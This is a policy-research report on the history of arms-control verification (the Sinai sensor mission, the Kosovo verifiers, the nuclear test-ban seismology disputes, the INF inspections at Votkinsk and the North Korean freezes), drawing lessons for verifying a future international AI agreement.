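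E-Systems signed its contract on 16 January 1976, 134 days after the signing of Sinai II. Building began a week later, specialists laid the four sensor fields in four days, and the system was fully working on 19 February, 34 days after the contract was signed. The work went quickly because little had to be invented or manufactured. Most of the sensors came from US military stores and had already been used in Vietnam, the Air Force lent communications equipment, and the builders had a stock of prefabricated concrete rooms intended for a motel in Florida.

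The rush caused some lasting problems, which Vannoni describes. Surveyors had marked the base camp site with rocks, but the builders could not find the rocks, and the ground there was unsuitable anyway. They moved the camp to a spot with no view of the western entrance to the Giddi Pass. The mission had no time to build another watch station, so patrols had to drive out to investigate alarms at the entrance until the mission installed a remote-controlled camera. The installers also mapped the sensors badly, and maintenance crews never found a few of them.

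The mission also cost more than planned. The government requested $20 million for the first year but had committed $29.7 million by the end of September 1976. The total reached $92.7 million by January 1980, according to Vannoni. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), an audit for Congress, judged the management generally satisfactory. It also noted related expenses of $13 million to help Egypt build its listening post and $10 million for UN equipment.

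E-Systems recruited easily, receiving about 6,000 applications for its first 150 jobs. By 1978 the mission had 160 staff, but only 34 of the contractor's employees operated the warning system. Another 104 did support work such as cooking, repairing vehicles and running the power station. The other 22 were government employees, who managed the mission, handled secure communications and dealt with the two armies.

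### How an alarm became a report

The mission used between 200 and 300 sensors, most of them in strings across the roads and trails. The most common type detected ground vibrations from a vehicle about 500 metres away or a person about 50 metres away. Technicians placed these sensors in lines of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle also set off the more distant ones, which gave a rough idea of its weight. Some sensors had a microphone that switched on for 15 seconds after three vibration alarms close together. Cables under the roads detected pressure, and infrared detectors showed which way an intruder was moving.

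None of these devices could detect whether a vehicle had permission to be there. About 6,000 vehicles crossed the sensor fields each month, nearly all of them legitimately. Torgerson's *Camels not deterred by surveillance* reports that low-flying aircraft, earth tremors, jogging UN soldiers and camels also set off alarms, and that an official showed a visiting reporter camel hoofbeats on a paper chart. Rodents chewed the electrical connectors for the salt left by the technicians' sweat until they began wearing gloves.

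On a typical day the sensors detected some 200 vehicles or other objects. Two operators in each of three watch stations tried to identify them with binoculars, a telescope or a night-vision device. They could identify vehicles up to 20 kilometres away by day and 5 kilometres away at night. The UN told the mission about authorised traffic in advance. If something looked suspicious and the operators could not identify it, a UN patrol went to intercept it.

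When the operators identified a violation, the American diplomat on duty at the base camp signed a written report and sent it to Egypt, Israel and the UN at the same time. The report could arrive within five minutes. The planners had wanted to send these alerts only to the listening posts in the buffer zone, but both governments insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries. A Joint Commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, with a UN chairman, met monthly to settle problems.

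To check the listening posts, an American liaison officer lived at the entrance to each one alongside an Egyptian or Israeli counterpart and counted the people, vehicles and weapons going in and out. The mission could also inspect the posts without notice. On the first day of operations, its director found several prohibited weapons at the Israeli post. When he followed up three days later, they were gone.

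By 24 January 1980 the mission had reported 90 violations. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt. The rest were 19 flights by unidentified aircraft and two intrusions by unauthorised people. Israeli forces were stationed beside the monitored area, so a small mistake could set off a sensor, while the Egyptian line was about eight kilometres away. The imbalance is therefore poor evidence that Israel was less willing to comply.

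All 90 violations were minor, and neither army tried to force its way through the passes, so the system never had to give warning of an attack. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* credits both governments with full cooperation from the start, but Vannoni describes lower-level officials as slow to accept the mission and reluctant to let it put radio relays on their facilities. Both accounts come from American institutions, though senior Egyptian and Israeli officials praised the mission.

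After Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, the mission's work expanded to checking troop levels and weapons across much of Sinai, which it did from early 1980 until April 1982, according to GAO. It could do so because it already had staff, buildings and working relations with both sides.

### The verifiers in Kosovo

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. In 1998 fighting between government forces and the separatist Kosovo Liberation Army drove more than 200,000 people from their homes. UN Security Council Resolution 1199 demanded a ceasefire and the withdrawal of units used against civilians.

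On 13 October the American envoy Richard Holbrooke reached a deal with Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. NATO authorised air strikes the same day, and participants in the talks told Loquai that this threat made the Yugoslav government give way. Three days later Yugoslavia and the OSCE signed an agreement for the OSCE to send up to 2,000 unarmed staff to Kosovo. Holbrooke wanted to call them "verifiers" because the word suggested a more active role than observing.

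The OSCE authorised "immediate start-up deployment" in Kosovo on 25 October (OSCE 1998), though it had no staff or budget ready. In the same decision, it asked member states for people and money and told its secretary general to draft a budget, according to OSCE's *Kosovo Verification Mission set up*. The Italian institute IAI called the mission by far the largest and most expensive the OSCE had ever established. Czaplinski recounts that the organisation's earlier missions in Yugoslavia never had more than 20 staff and ended in 1993, when the government refused to extend them.

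A small technical team from the OSCE's mission in Bosnia arrived first, by 17 October (Reuters, *OSCE technicians arrive in Kosovo to prepare the way*, 1998). The Kosovo Diplomatic Observer Mission, whose American, European and Russian teams had been touring the province since the summer, did most of the early monitoring. Without these observers, the OSCE would have had hardly anyone on the roads in the first weeks of the truce. It later absorbed them.

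The build-up in Kosovo took months because the OSCE had neither the people nor the equipment ready, according to Irenees, a website on peace research. On 29 January 1999, 96 days after authorising the mission, the OSCE announced that it had 1,020 international staff, about half the planned number (OSCE 1999). Newcomers took a four-day course before going to the headquarters in Pristina, to one of five regional centres, or to a smaller field office. The mission had about 1,400 people when it withdrew.

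The Kosovo verifiers had to judge whether all parties were complying with Resolution 1199, supervise elections and recommend further steps. Some also helped restore electricity and rebuild schools, according to Irenees (2007). The verifiers relied for protection on the Yugoslav and Serbian police, whose conduct they were also checking, whereas UN soldiers guarded the American camp in Sinai.

The truce allowed many displaced people to return home before winter, but it did not last. The Kosovo Liberation Army moved into areas that government forces had left, and government forces came back. On 16 January verifiers found the bodies of more than 40 ethnic Albanians in the village of Račak, where Serbian forces had carried out an operation the day before. The mission's head, William Walker, publicly accused the security forces of a massacre. The Yugoslav government ordered him to leave and then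 suspended the order under international pressure. Peace talks in France failed, fighting intensified, and the OSCE withdrew its verifiers on 20 March. NATO began its air campaign on 24 March.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Sinai | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Both governments wanted the mission | Yugoslavia agreed under threat of air strikes; the Kosovo Liberation Army did not sign |
| Task | Watch two passes and two listening posts | Verify compliance with a ceasefire and withdrawals; supervise elections |
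| Area | About 620 km² of thinly populated desert | About 10,900 km², with roughly two million people |
| Staffing | More than 100 people on site after five months | 1,020 people after three and a half months |
| After a violation | A report to both sides within minutes, then a Joint Commission | Reports to the OSCE, the UN and the Yugoslav government; no commission with both warring sides |

Slow staffing was probably not the main reason the Kosovo mission failed. The OSCE put far more people in the field, in less time, than the Americans did in Sinai. The Americans could take five months to prepare because UN troops already separated the armies and Israel would keep the passes until the system was ready. In Kosovo, the verifiers had to cover a whole province from the first day of the truce. A full team in November might have discouraged both sides from retaking ground. But by January there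 were about a thousand verifiers, who reported the killings at Račak within a day, and the fighting still continued.

The parties' consent probably mattered more. In Sinai, Egypt was recovering territory and Israel was gaining warning time and American support, so both had reason to settle reported violations quietly rather than let the arrangement collapse. In Kosovo, the two sides were still fighting over who would rule the province. A reported violation could also be used to argue for NATO air strikes, so the Yugoslav government had reason to resist the verifiers, and the Kosovo Liberation Army had reason to welcome evidence against the government.

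Because the task in Sinai was narrow, planners could write a contract for it in weeks, and technicians could learn to use the sensors in a five-day course. There was also little to argue about, since a vehicle either had permission to enter or did not. A verifier in Kosovo, by contrast, might have to decide who had fired first, or whether a police operation was a legitimate response to an ambush. But the task in Sinai could be narrow only because Egypt and Israel had already agreed where their armies would stand, and because the terrain forced tanks through two passes.

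With only two cases, which differ in every row of the table, we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The Sinai conflict was between states and the Kosovo conflict was within one, and Egypt and Israel might have kept the peace without any sensors. The comparison makes it plausible that a narrow task helps a new mission start quickly and avoid disputes, but it gives no reason to think that a narrow task can save a deal the parties no longer want.

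An AI agreement could copy the narrow task more easily than the other advantages. New inspectors could quickly learn to check whether a listed data centre is switched off, while whether a company is doing dangerous research is open to endless dispute. However, a mission that only checked listed data centres would miss small-scale research. The United States and China would also have trouble finding an outsider that both trusted as much as Egypt and Israel trusted the Americans. When the director of the Sinai mission suggested in 1977 replacing some of its support staff with people from other countries, Egypt and Israel both refused.

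## What happened when arms agreements came before the instruments to check them?

The Sinai mission could start quickly because its sensors were already in military stores. But in three nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the measuring method was missing, disputed or late. In 1963 the two governments left underground tests out of a test ban because they thought they couldn't reliably check them. From 1976 they observed a limit on the size of underground tests even though their measurements were uncertain, and in 1988 they tried out their instruments together. That summer, American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory began measuring railcars by hand while they waited for an X-ray machine.

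### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

By the mid-1950s fallout from nuclear tests had become a public issue. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Both superpowers saw a need to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about how to start, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The Soviets wanted to stop testing first and build a control system later, because they feared that inspections without a treaty would help American spies. The Americans wanted controls first, because a closed society might test in secret and gain a lead.

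Underground tests were the hardest to police. Their radioactive debris stays buried, so distant monitors can rely only on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In mid-1958 scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

That July, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to detect violations of a ban. They accepted only one way of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, known as first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. A downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion, but only if it stands out from the background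 noise. The Western experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations. They also refused to rely on existing Soviet stations, where someone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

The number of control posts depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify.

| Plan | Control posts on land | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet opening proposal | 100 to 110 | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
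| American calculation | About 650 | Identify 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| Agreed system, based on a British proposal | 160 to 170, plus about 10 ships | Identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |

The conference agreed on the compromise in August, after seven weeks. The remaining 10% of events would need an on-site inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from a Soviet figure of 20 a year to an American figure of 100. The West wanted every unexplained event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

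No one had yet built a control post. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, gives a suggested staff of about 30 specialists per post. The network would have needed about 5,000 of them, when only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology. Two years later Britain proposed taking six years to build 180 posts, according to the press report *Control Posts Considered*. A treaty signed in 1958 would have run for years without its full control system.

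### A moratorium without a control system

The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower proposed that talks on a treaty begin on 31 October, and offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviets also stopped theirs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all ran extensive test series in the ten weeks before the talks. The halt that followed lasted almost three years, and the parties never agreed on a control system for it.

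New data soon complicated the talks. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told the Soviets that underground tests in Nevada the previous October, part of the Hardtack II series, had contradicted the experts' figures. The agreed network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, not 5 as they had estimated. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. He was extrapolating from little data, because only two of the eight underground explosions had produced usable seismic readings.

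A theory about how to hide nuclear tests did further damage. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would barely strain the surrounding rock, which could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Hans Bethe, the physicist who presented the theory with Latter, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because the idea implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

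The two sides also argued about who would staff the posts. In February 1959 the Soviet delegate rejected international crews even in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden, according to *Deadlock at Geneva*. A year later the United States proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the threshold if everyone also refrained from smaller tests. They later offered three inspections a year on their territory, while the Americans wanted twenty.

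At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned the moratorium and began its largest test series so far, which included a bomb of about 58 megatons. A panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium. American officials had not even let their weapons laboratories buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for testing. The United States managed a small underground test in mid-September but resumed atmospheric testing only in April 1962.

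The agreed network would not have prevented this, because its posts could detect explosions but not preparations for them. In 1962 the United States therefore proposed that heads of state regularly declare that no preparations were under way, and that each side be allowed to inspect the other's declared test sites. A halt to AI training would leave a similar gap, because a developer could design its next model, collect data and order chips while every known cluster was idle.

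### Vela and the treaty that left out underground tests

The doubts about detection led to research. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided it. Under Project Vela, run by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, scientists found that seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the noise. Vela also paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100.

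Some results were less encouraging. In December 1961, Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico, produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Analysts also estimated Gnome's depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have made it look like an earthquake. Its actual depth was about 350 metres. Under criteria the Soviets had proposed, inspectors would have searched the wrong area.

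American officials' confidence in detecting underground nuclear tests changed within months. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* shows that in March 1962 the United States still saw no reason to change its view that underground tests required an international control system. By July, according to Time, new findings had made it much easier than expected to tell a blast from an earthquake, and President Kennedy called his advisers together to reconsider the American position. In August the United States and Britain offered the Soviets either a comprehensive ban with fewer inspections or a partial ban without a control system, but the Soviets rejected both.

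After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the gap narrowed to Kennedy wanting eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offering two or three. When neither would move further, Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and in July 1963 negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and did not mention verification. Each party would rely on its own national technical means, such as seismic stations and aircraft.

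Narrowing the rule moved the signatories' tests underground, which prevented most of their fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Richards and Zavales conclude that the pessimists had badly underestimated seismology. By the late 1960s it could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, and the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion; the real number was about zero. Evasion was also harder than expected in theory. By 1965 Vela had spent more than $3.2 million on plans for a cavity to hide a 100-ton explosion without starting to build it.

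But officials in 1959 could not have known which way their estimates were wrong. Better instruments might still not have produced a comprehensive ban, because the Soviets regarded inspections as espionage and Kennedy lacked enough support in Congress. Doubts about seismology proved exaggerated, but that does not mean doubts about AI verification will too. Earthquakes do not adapt to avoid detection, while a developer could rewrite software to make training look like inference, probably for far less money than it takes to dig a cavity.

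### The argument over 150 kilotons

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The American arms control agency had recommended 75, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow before the US defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, and they think 150 was chosen to suit the American weapons programme. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had nearly two years to test larger warheads.

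Monitors could easily detect tests of this size but had trouble measuring them. They averaged the magnitude *m* from many stations and converted it into a yield *Y* in kilotons with a formula based on earlier explosions:

m = A + B log Y + correction for the test site

The Americans took A and B mainly from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits them better. Richards and Zavales cite later formulas, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Semipalatinsk. By these formulas, a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would register about 6.08, and applying the Nevada formula to that reading would give a yield of roughly 470 kilotons.

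American officials had known about this kind of error since the mid-1960s, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction supported by the data, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Under the two formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton test would still look like about 265 kilotons with half the correction. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

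The estimates also contained random error. Officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses warned Congress that a test measured at 150 might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less, and an equal chance of registering above 600, so a cheat could not count on the error to hide a violation. This answers the worry about random error well, but a wrong site correction shifts every estimate the same way. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but random error could explain them all.

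Analysts could have reduced both errors. Combining *n* independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of *K*, would reduce the overall factor to K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two would give about 1.5. To find the right site correction, analysts needed data from Soviet explosions of known size. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of such data, but only on ratification. Some senators would not ratify because the measurements were uncertain, and this delayed the data that would have reduced the uncertainty. The governments finally exchanged the data in June 1988. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid this problem by exchanging reference data when they sign.

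In the meantime, both countries said they were keeping to the limit. They carried out about 500 tests between 1976 and 1990. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the uncertainty because they thought monitors would notice repeated large violations, while a single one would bring little military advantage. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Seismology improved, but later administrations became less willing to tolerate its errors.

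Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay one. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban, as saying that some colleagues welcomed long discussions of monitoring methods because they would delay it. His account is good evidence of some officials' motives, but others had technical doubts. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, also concluded that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough for effective verification.

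### What the joint experiment measured

The Reagan administration wanted to replace measurements taken from a distance with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Analysts use that speed and the properties of the rock to estimate the yield. The administration claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but near 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also requires notice and access, so it cannot detect secret tests.

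In 1987 the two governments brought specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed that each country would explode one device at its own test site while the other measured the blast.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the legal limit. TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit, and it may well have been, since an instrument with a 30% error will sometimes give a reading over the limit for a legal test.

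The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from seismic data, very close to the on-site measurements. The two explosions let specialists compare methods on the same events, and both sides learned to work at test sites that had been closed to them, but two explosions were too few to establish how accurate either method was in general.

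In early 1990 the US government stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested them. The two presidents signed new verification rules in June, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, so the Americans never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the treaty. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) records that teams from the other side monitored one American test in 1991 and another in 1992, after which both countries stopped testing.

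### An inspection agency in under six months

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors would visit bases, watch missiles being destroyed and check that no new ones were made, but the United States had no organisation to do this.

A military task force had begun planning an inspection agency a week before the INF Treaty was signed. President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 staff joined him a week later in temporary offices. By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors and escorts. The first inspections took place on 1 July, 168 days after Reagan's order.

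The agency saved time by taking most of its people from the armed forces and having the Defense Nuclear Agency handle logistics and the Defense Intelligence College organise training, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Lajoie knew he could not write full procedures in time. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he recalls in the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. He chose every team chief himself, mostly Russian-speaking officers with at least 15 years' service, because teams inside the Soviet Union would have no direct contact with Washington. The teams practised on American missile sites before the treaty took effect.

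The American inspectors had 60 days to complete their first visits to 130 sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The agency was short of support staff and people worked 60 to 70 hours a week, but it had carried out 245 missions by June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The Soviets sent their own inspectors to American sites. Washington and Beijing could also inspect each other if they could not agree on a neutral body, although the Americans had almost seven months between signing the treaty and starting inspections.

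### At the Votkinsk gate without the X-ray machine

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. Inspectors therefore had to make sure no SS-20 left in an SS-25 canister.

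The Americans could keep up to 30 people at the factory gate day and night but could not go inside. They planned to install CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that would show the dimensions of a missile inside its railcar. The first 24 inspectors arrived in early July 1988, almost 21 months before CargoScan was in use. Until then they inspected and measured the cargo by hand. They could also choose a canister and have it opened eight times a year.

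Whether this was enough depended on the scale of the cheating. If 80 canisters left the factory in a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. The Soviets might have smuggled out a single missile, but producing many would have been risky.

CargoScan was late partly because it needed Soviet cooperation at every stage. In June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents and Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings. The Americans then had to ship and test the equipment before Soviet officials approved the operating procedures. The two governments signed an agreement on equipment and procedures that December, but in February 1990 Soviet officials raised further concerns about data storage, joint operation and X-ray safety.

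On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it with CargoScan, but the Soviets did not accept that the system was ready. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they would move it out. The American commander declared that they were violating the treaty, had the railcar photographed and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after manual inspection but without a scan.

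Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and that Washington feared critics would use the dispute against new arms agreements. The governments sent experts to Votkinsk. They spent five days reviewing the procedures and agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without making CargoScan less effective. The machine was working by the end of March.

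UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) finds that success in settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology. In March 1990 both governments wanted the treaty to survive. The manual checks also helped, because they gave the inspectors some evidence about what was leaving even without the scanner. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles covered by the treaty.

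### Which response would suit an AI agreement?

Narrowing a rule makes sense if the parties can tolerate the activity it leaves out. A ban limited to very large training runs could start with relatively simple checks, but developers could shift their effort to smaller experiments and better algorithms, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. That may be acceptable for three months, but it is a greater risk if the narrow rule becomes permanent. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, but progress can be slow. Countries did not agree on a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

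Parties that accept uncertainty need to agree on what counts as evidence of a breach. If inspectors could estimate training compute only to within a factor of two, with errors equally likely in either direction, a developer who trained right up to the cap would appear to exceed it half the time. The parties would need to decide in advance how large an apparent excess justifies an accusation, and what further check should come first.

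A cruder check is useful only if inspectors have the right to carry it out. The Americans at Votkinsk could ask to have a canister opened because the treaty gave them that right, whether or not CargoScan worked. An AI agreement that relied only on a new monitoring device would leave inspectors with no check to carry out if the host refused to approve the device.

Testing instruments jointly can resolve disagreements about accuracy, but the second explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment came nine months after the decision to hold the experiment, and the treaty entered into force more than two years after that. The parties to a three-month interim AI agreement would need to begin joint tests before they signed.

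## How were nuclear freezes in North Korea and Iran checked while talks went on?

Diplomats have used nuclear freezes to gain time for negotiations, and an interim AI agreement would serve a similar purpose. North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years from 1994 and for 21 months from 2007, and Iran halted the most alarming parts of its uranium enrichment in January 2014. IAEA inspectors could confirm all three freezes at the sites they covered. But North Korea was pursuing enrichment elsewhere, and it twice expelled the inspectors when its bargain with other governments broke down.

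| Freeze | Date of the deal | Inspectors' first confirmation | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Agreed Framework | 21 October 1994 | Late November 1994, after about five weeks | North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 |
| North Korea, ad hoc arrangement | 13 February 2007 | 17 July 2007, after five months | North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 |
| Iran, Joint Plan of Action | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014, after eight weeks | The 2015 nuclear deal replaced it in January 2016 |

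### Why a halt is easier to check than a limit

Little should change at an idle plant, so inspectors can seal a valve, photograph a half-built reactor or point a camera at a fuel store, then check for changes. A broken seal or a new wall is evidence of a breach, even if inspectors don't know how much the plant has produced.

When a plant is allowed to run, material moves through it every day, so inspectors must measure what goes in and out and compare it with the limit. Carlson, writing for the website 38 North, says that if a deal let North Korea continue enriching uranium, negotiators would have to limit the level of enrichment and the size of the stock, and the plant would need the most rigorous safeguards.

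In 1994 the IAEA pointed out that many parts of its monitoring system in North Korea, including the cameras and seals, required regular visits by inspectors.

### Yongbyon under seal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single round of reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The inspectors concluded there had been several rounds, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that the inspectors could no longer establish the reactor's history.

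A visit by former President Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and talks produced the Agreed Framework that October. According to the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants within a month and eventually dismantle them. The United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern reactors by a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would receive fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year.

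North Korea's freeze covered a small working reactor, a reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors still under construction. Inspectors visited between 23 and 28 November and confirmed that all work had stopped. At the three finished plants they relied mainly on seals, backed by cameras. Where North Korea would not allow a seal, they inspected with 20 to 60 minutes' notice. At the unfinished reactors they compared new photographs with an initial set. In 1998 this required only two or three inspectors living at Yongbyon, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1998).

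Even idle plants caused disputes. North Korea insisted on running the mixers in the reprocessing plant briefly each month so that they would still work if the deal collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs but could not be sure that the mixers stayed off the rest of the time. North Korea eventually agreed to sensors that would record when the motors ran, to be installed from October 1998, almost four years into the freeze. It also wanted to move 8,000 fresh fuel rods, a full load, into the reactor building for "maintenance". The IAEA objected that this was incompatible with the freeze.

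North Korea was much less willing to let inspectors investigate its past. It refused to let them monitor its liquid waste tanks, take samples at the reprocessing plant or measure the plutonium in the used fuel. The Agreed Framework had postponed these questions until a large part of the new reactor project was complete, and North Korea called the requests premature. But some of the radioactive traces that could reveal the reactor's history were decaying, and the parties had not agreed how to preserve the evidence in the meantime.

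Critics said that the delay rewarded North Korea for breaking its treaty obligations. American officials answered that North Korea would not give way and that the United States would lose little if the deal failed early. By then, they said, North Korea would have gained only some oil and technical help while its plants stood idle. This was a reasonable defence of a temporary freeze, but it weakened as the years passed. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, and North Korea refused to discuss a plan for the work.

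### Enrichment outside the frozen sites

A country can also make bombs from uranium by enriching it until most of it is the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes, can do this in an ordinary-looking building. The seals at Yongbyon could not reveal such a plant elsewhere, and the Agreed Framework gave inspectors no immediate right to search the country.

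In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied this. The consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze, and ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January.

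Stronger evidence of enrichment came later. In November 2010 North Korea revealed that it had been enriching uranium, according to the UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011). That month it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. His hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009. Few specialists believed that North Korea could have built and mastered so large a plant in 19 months without earlier work elsewhere. The plant's existence does not establish how far the programme had advanced by 2002, when American officials may have overestimated its progress.

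After the freeze collapsed, North Korea made faster progress at the site that inspectors had been watching. It restarted the reactor and reprocessed the roughly 8,000 used fuel rods that had been sealed in canisters. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

### The second freeze, from 2007 to 2009

Four months after the test, North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to shut Yongbyon again. Inspectors were supposed to return within 60 days, but a dispute over about $25 million of North Korean money in a Macau bank delayed them. When the dispute ended, the technical work went quickly. An IAEA team spent four days in North Korea in late June agreeing on an "ad hoc arrangement", the agency's board approved it on 9 July, and inspectors arrived five days later. By 17 July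 they had confirmed that the five facilities were shut down.

The new arrangement gave inspectors better access to the frozen plants than the first one had. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007), North Korea agreed to let them visit any location in the three main plants where they could not use seals or cameras. It also let them monitor the nuclear waste at the reprocessing plant, something it had refused to allow for years.

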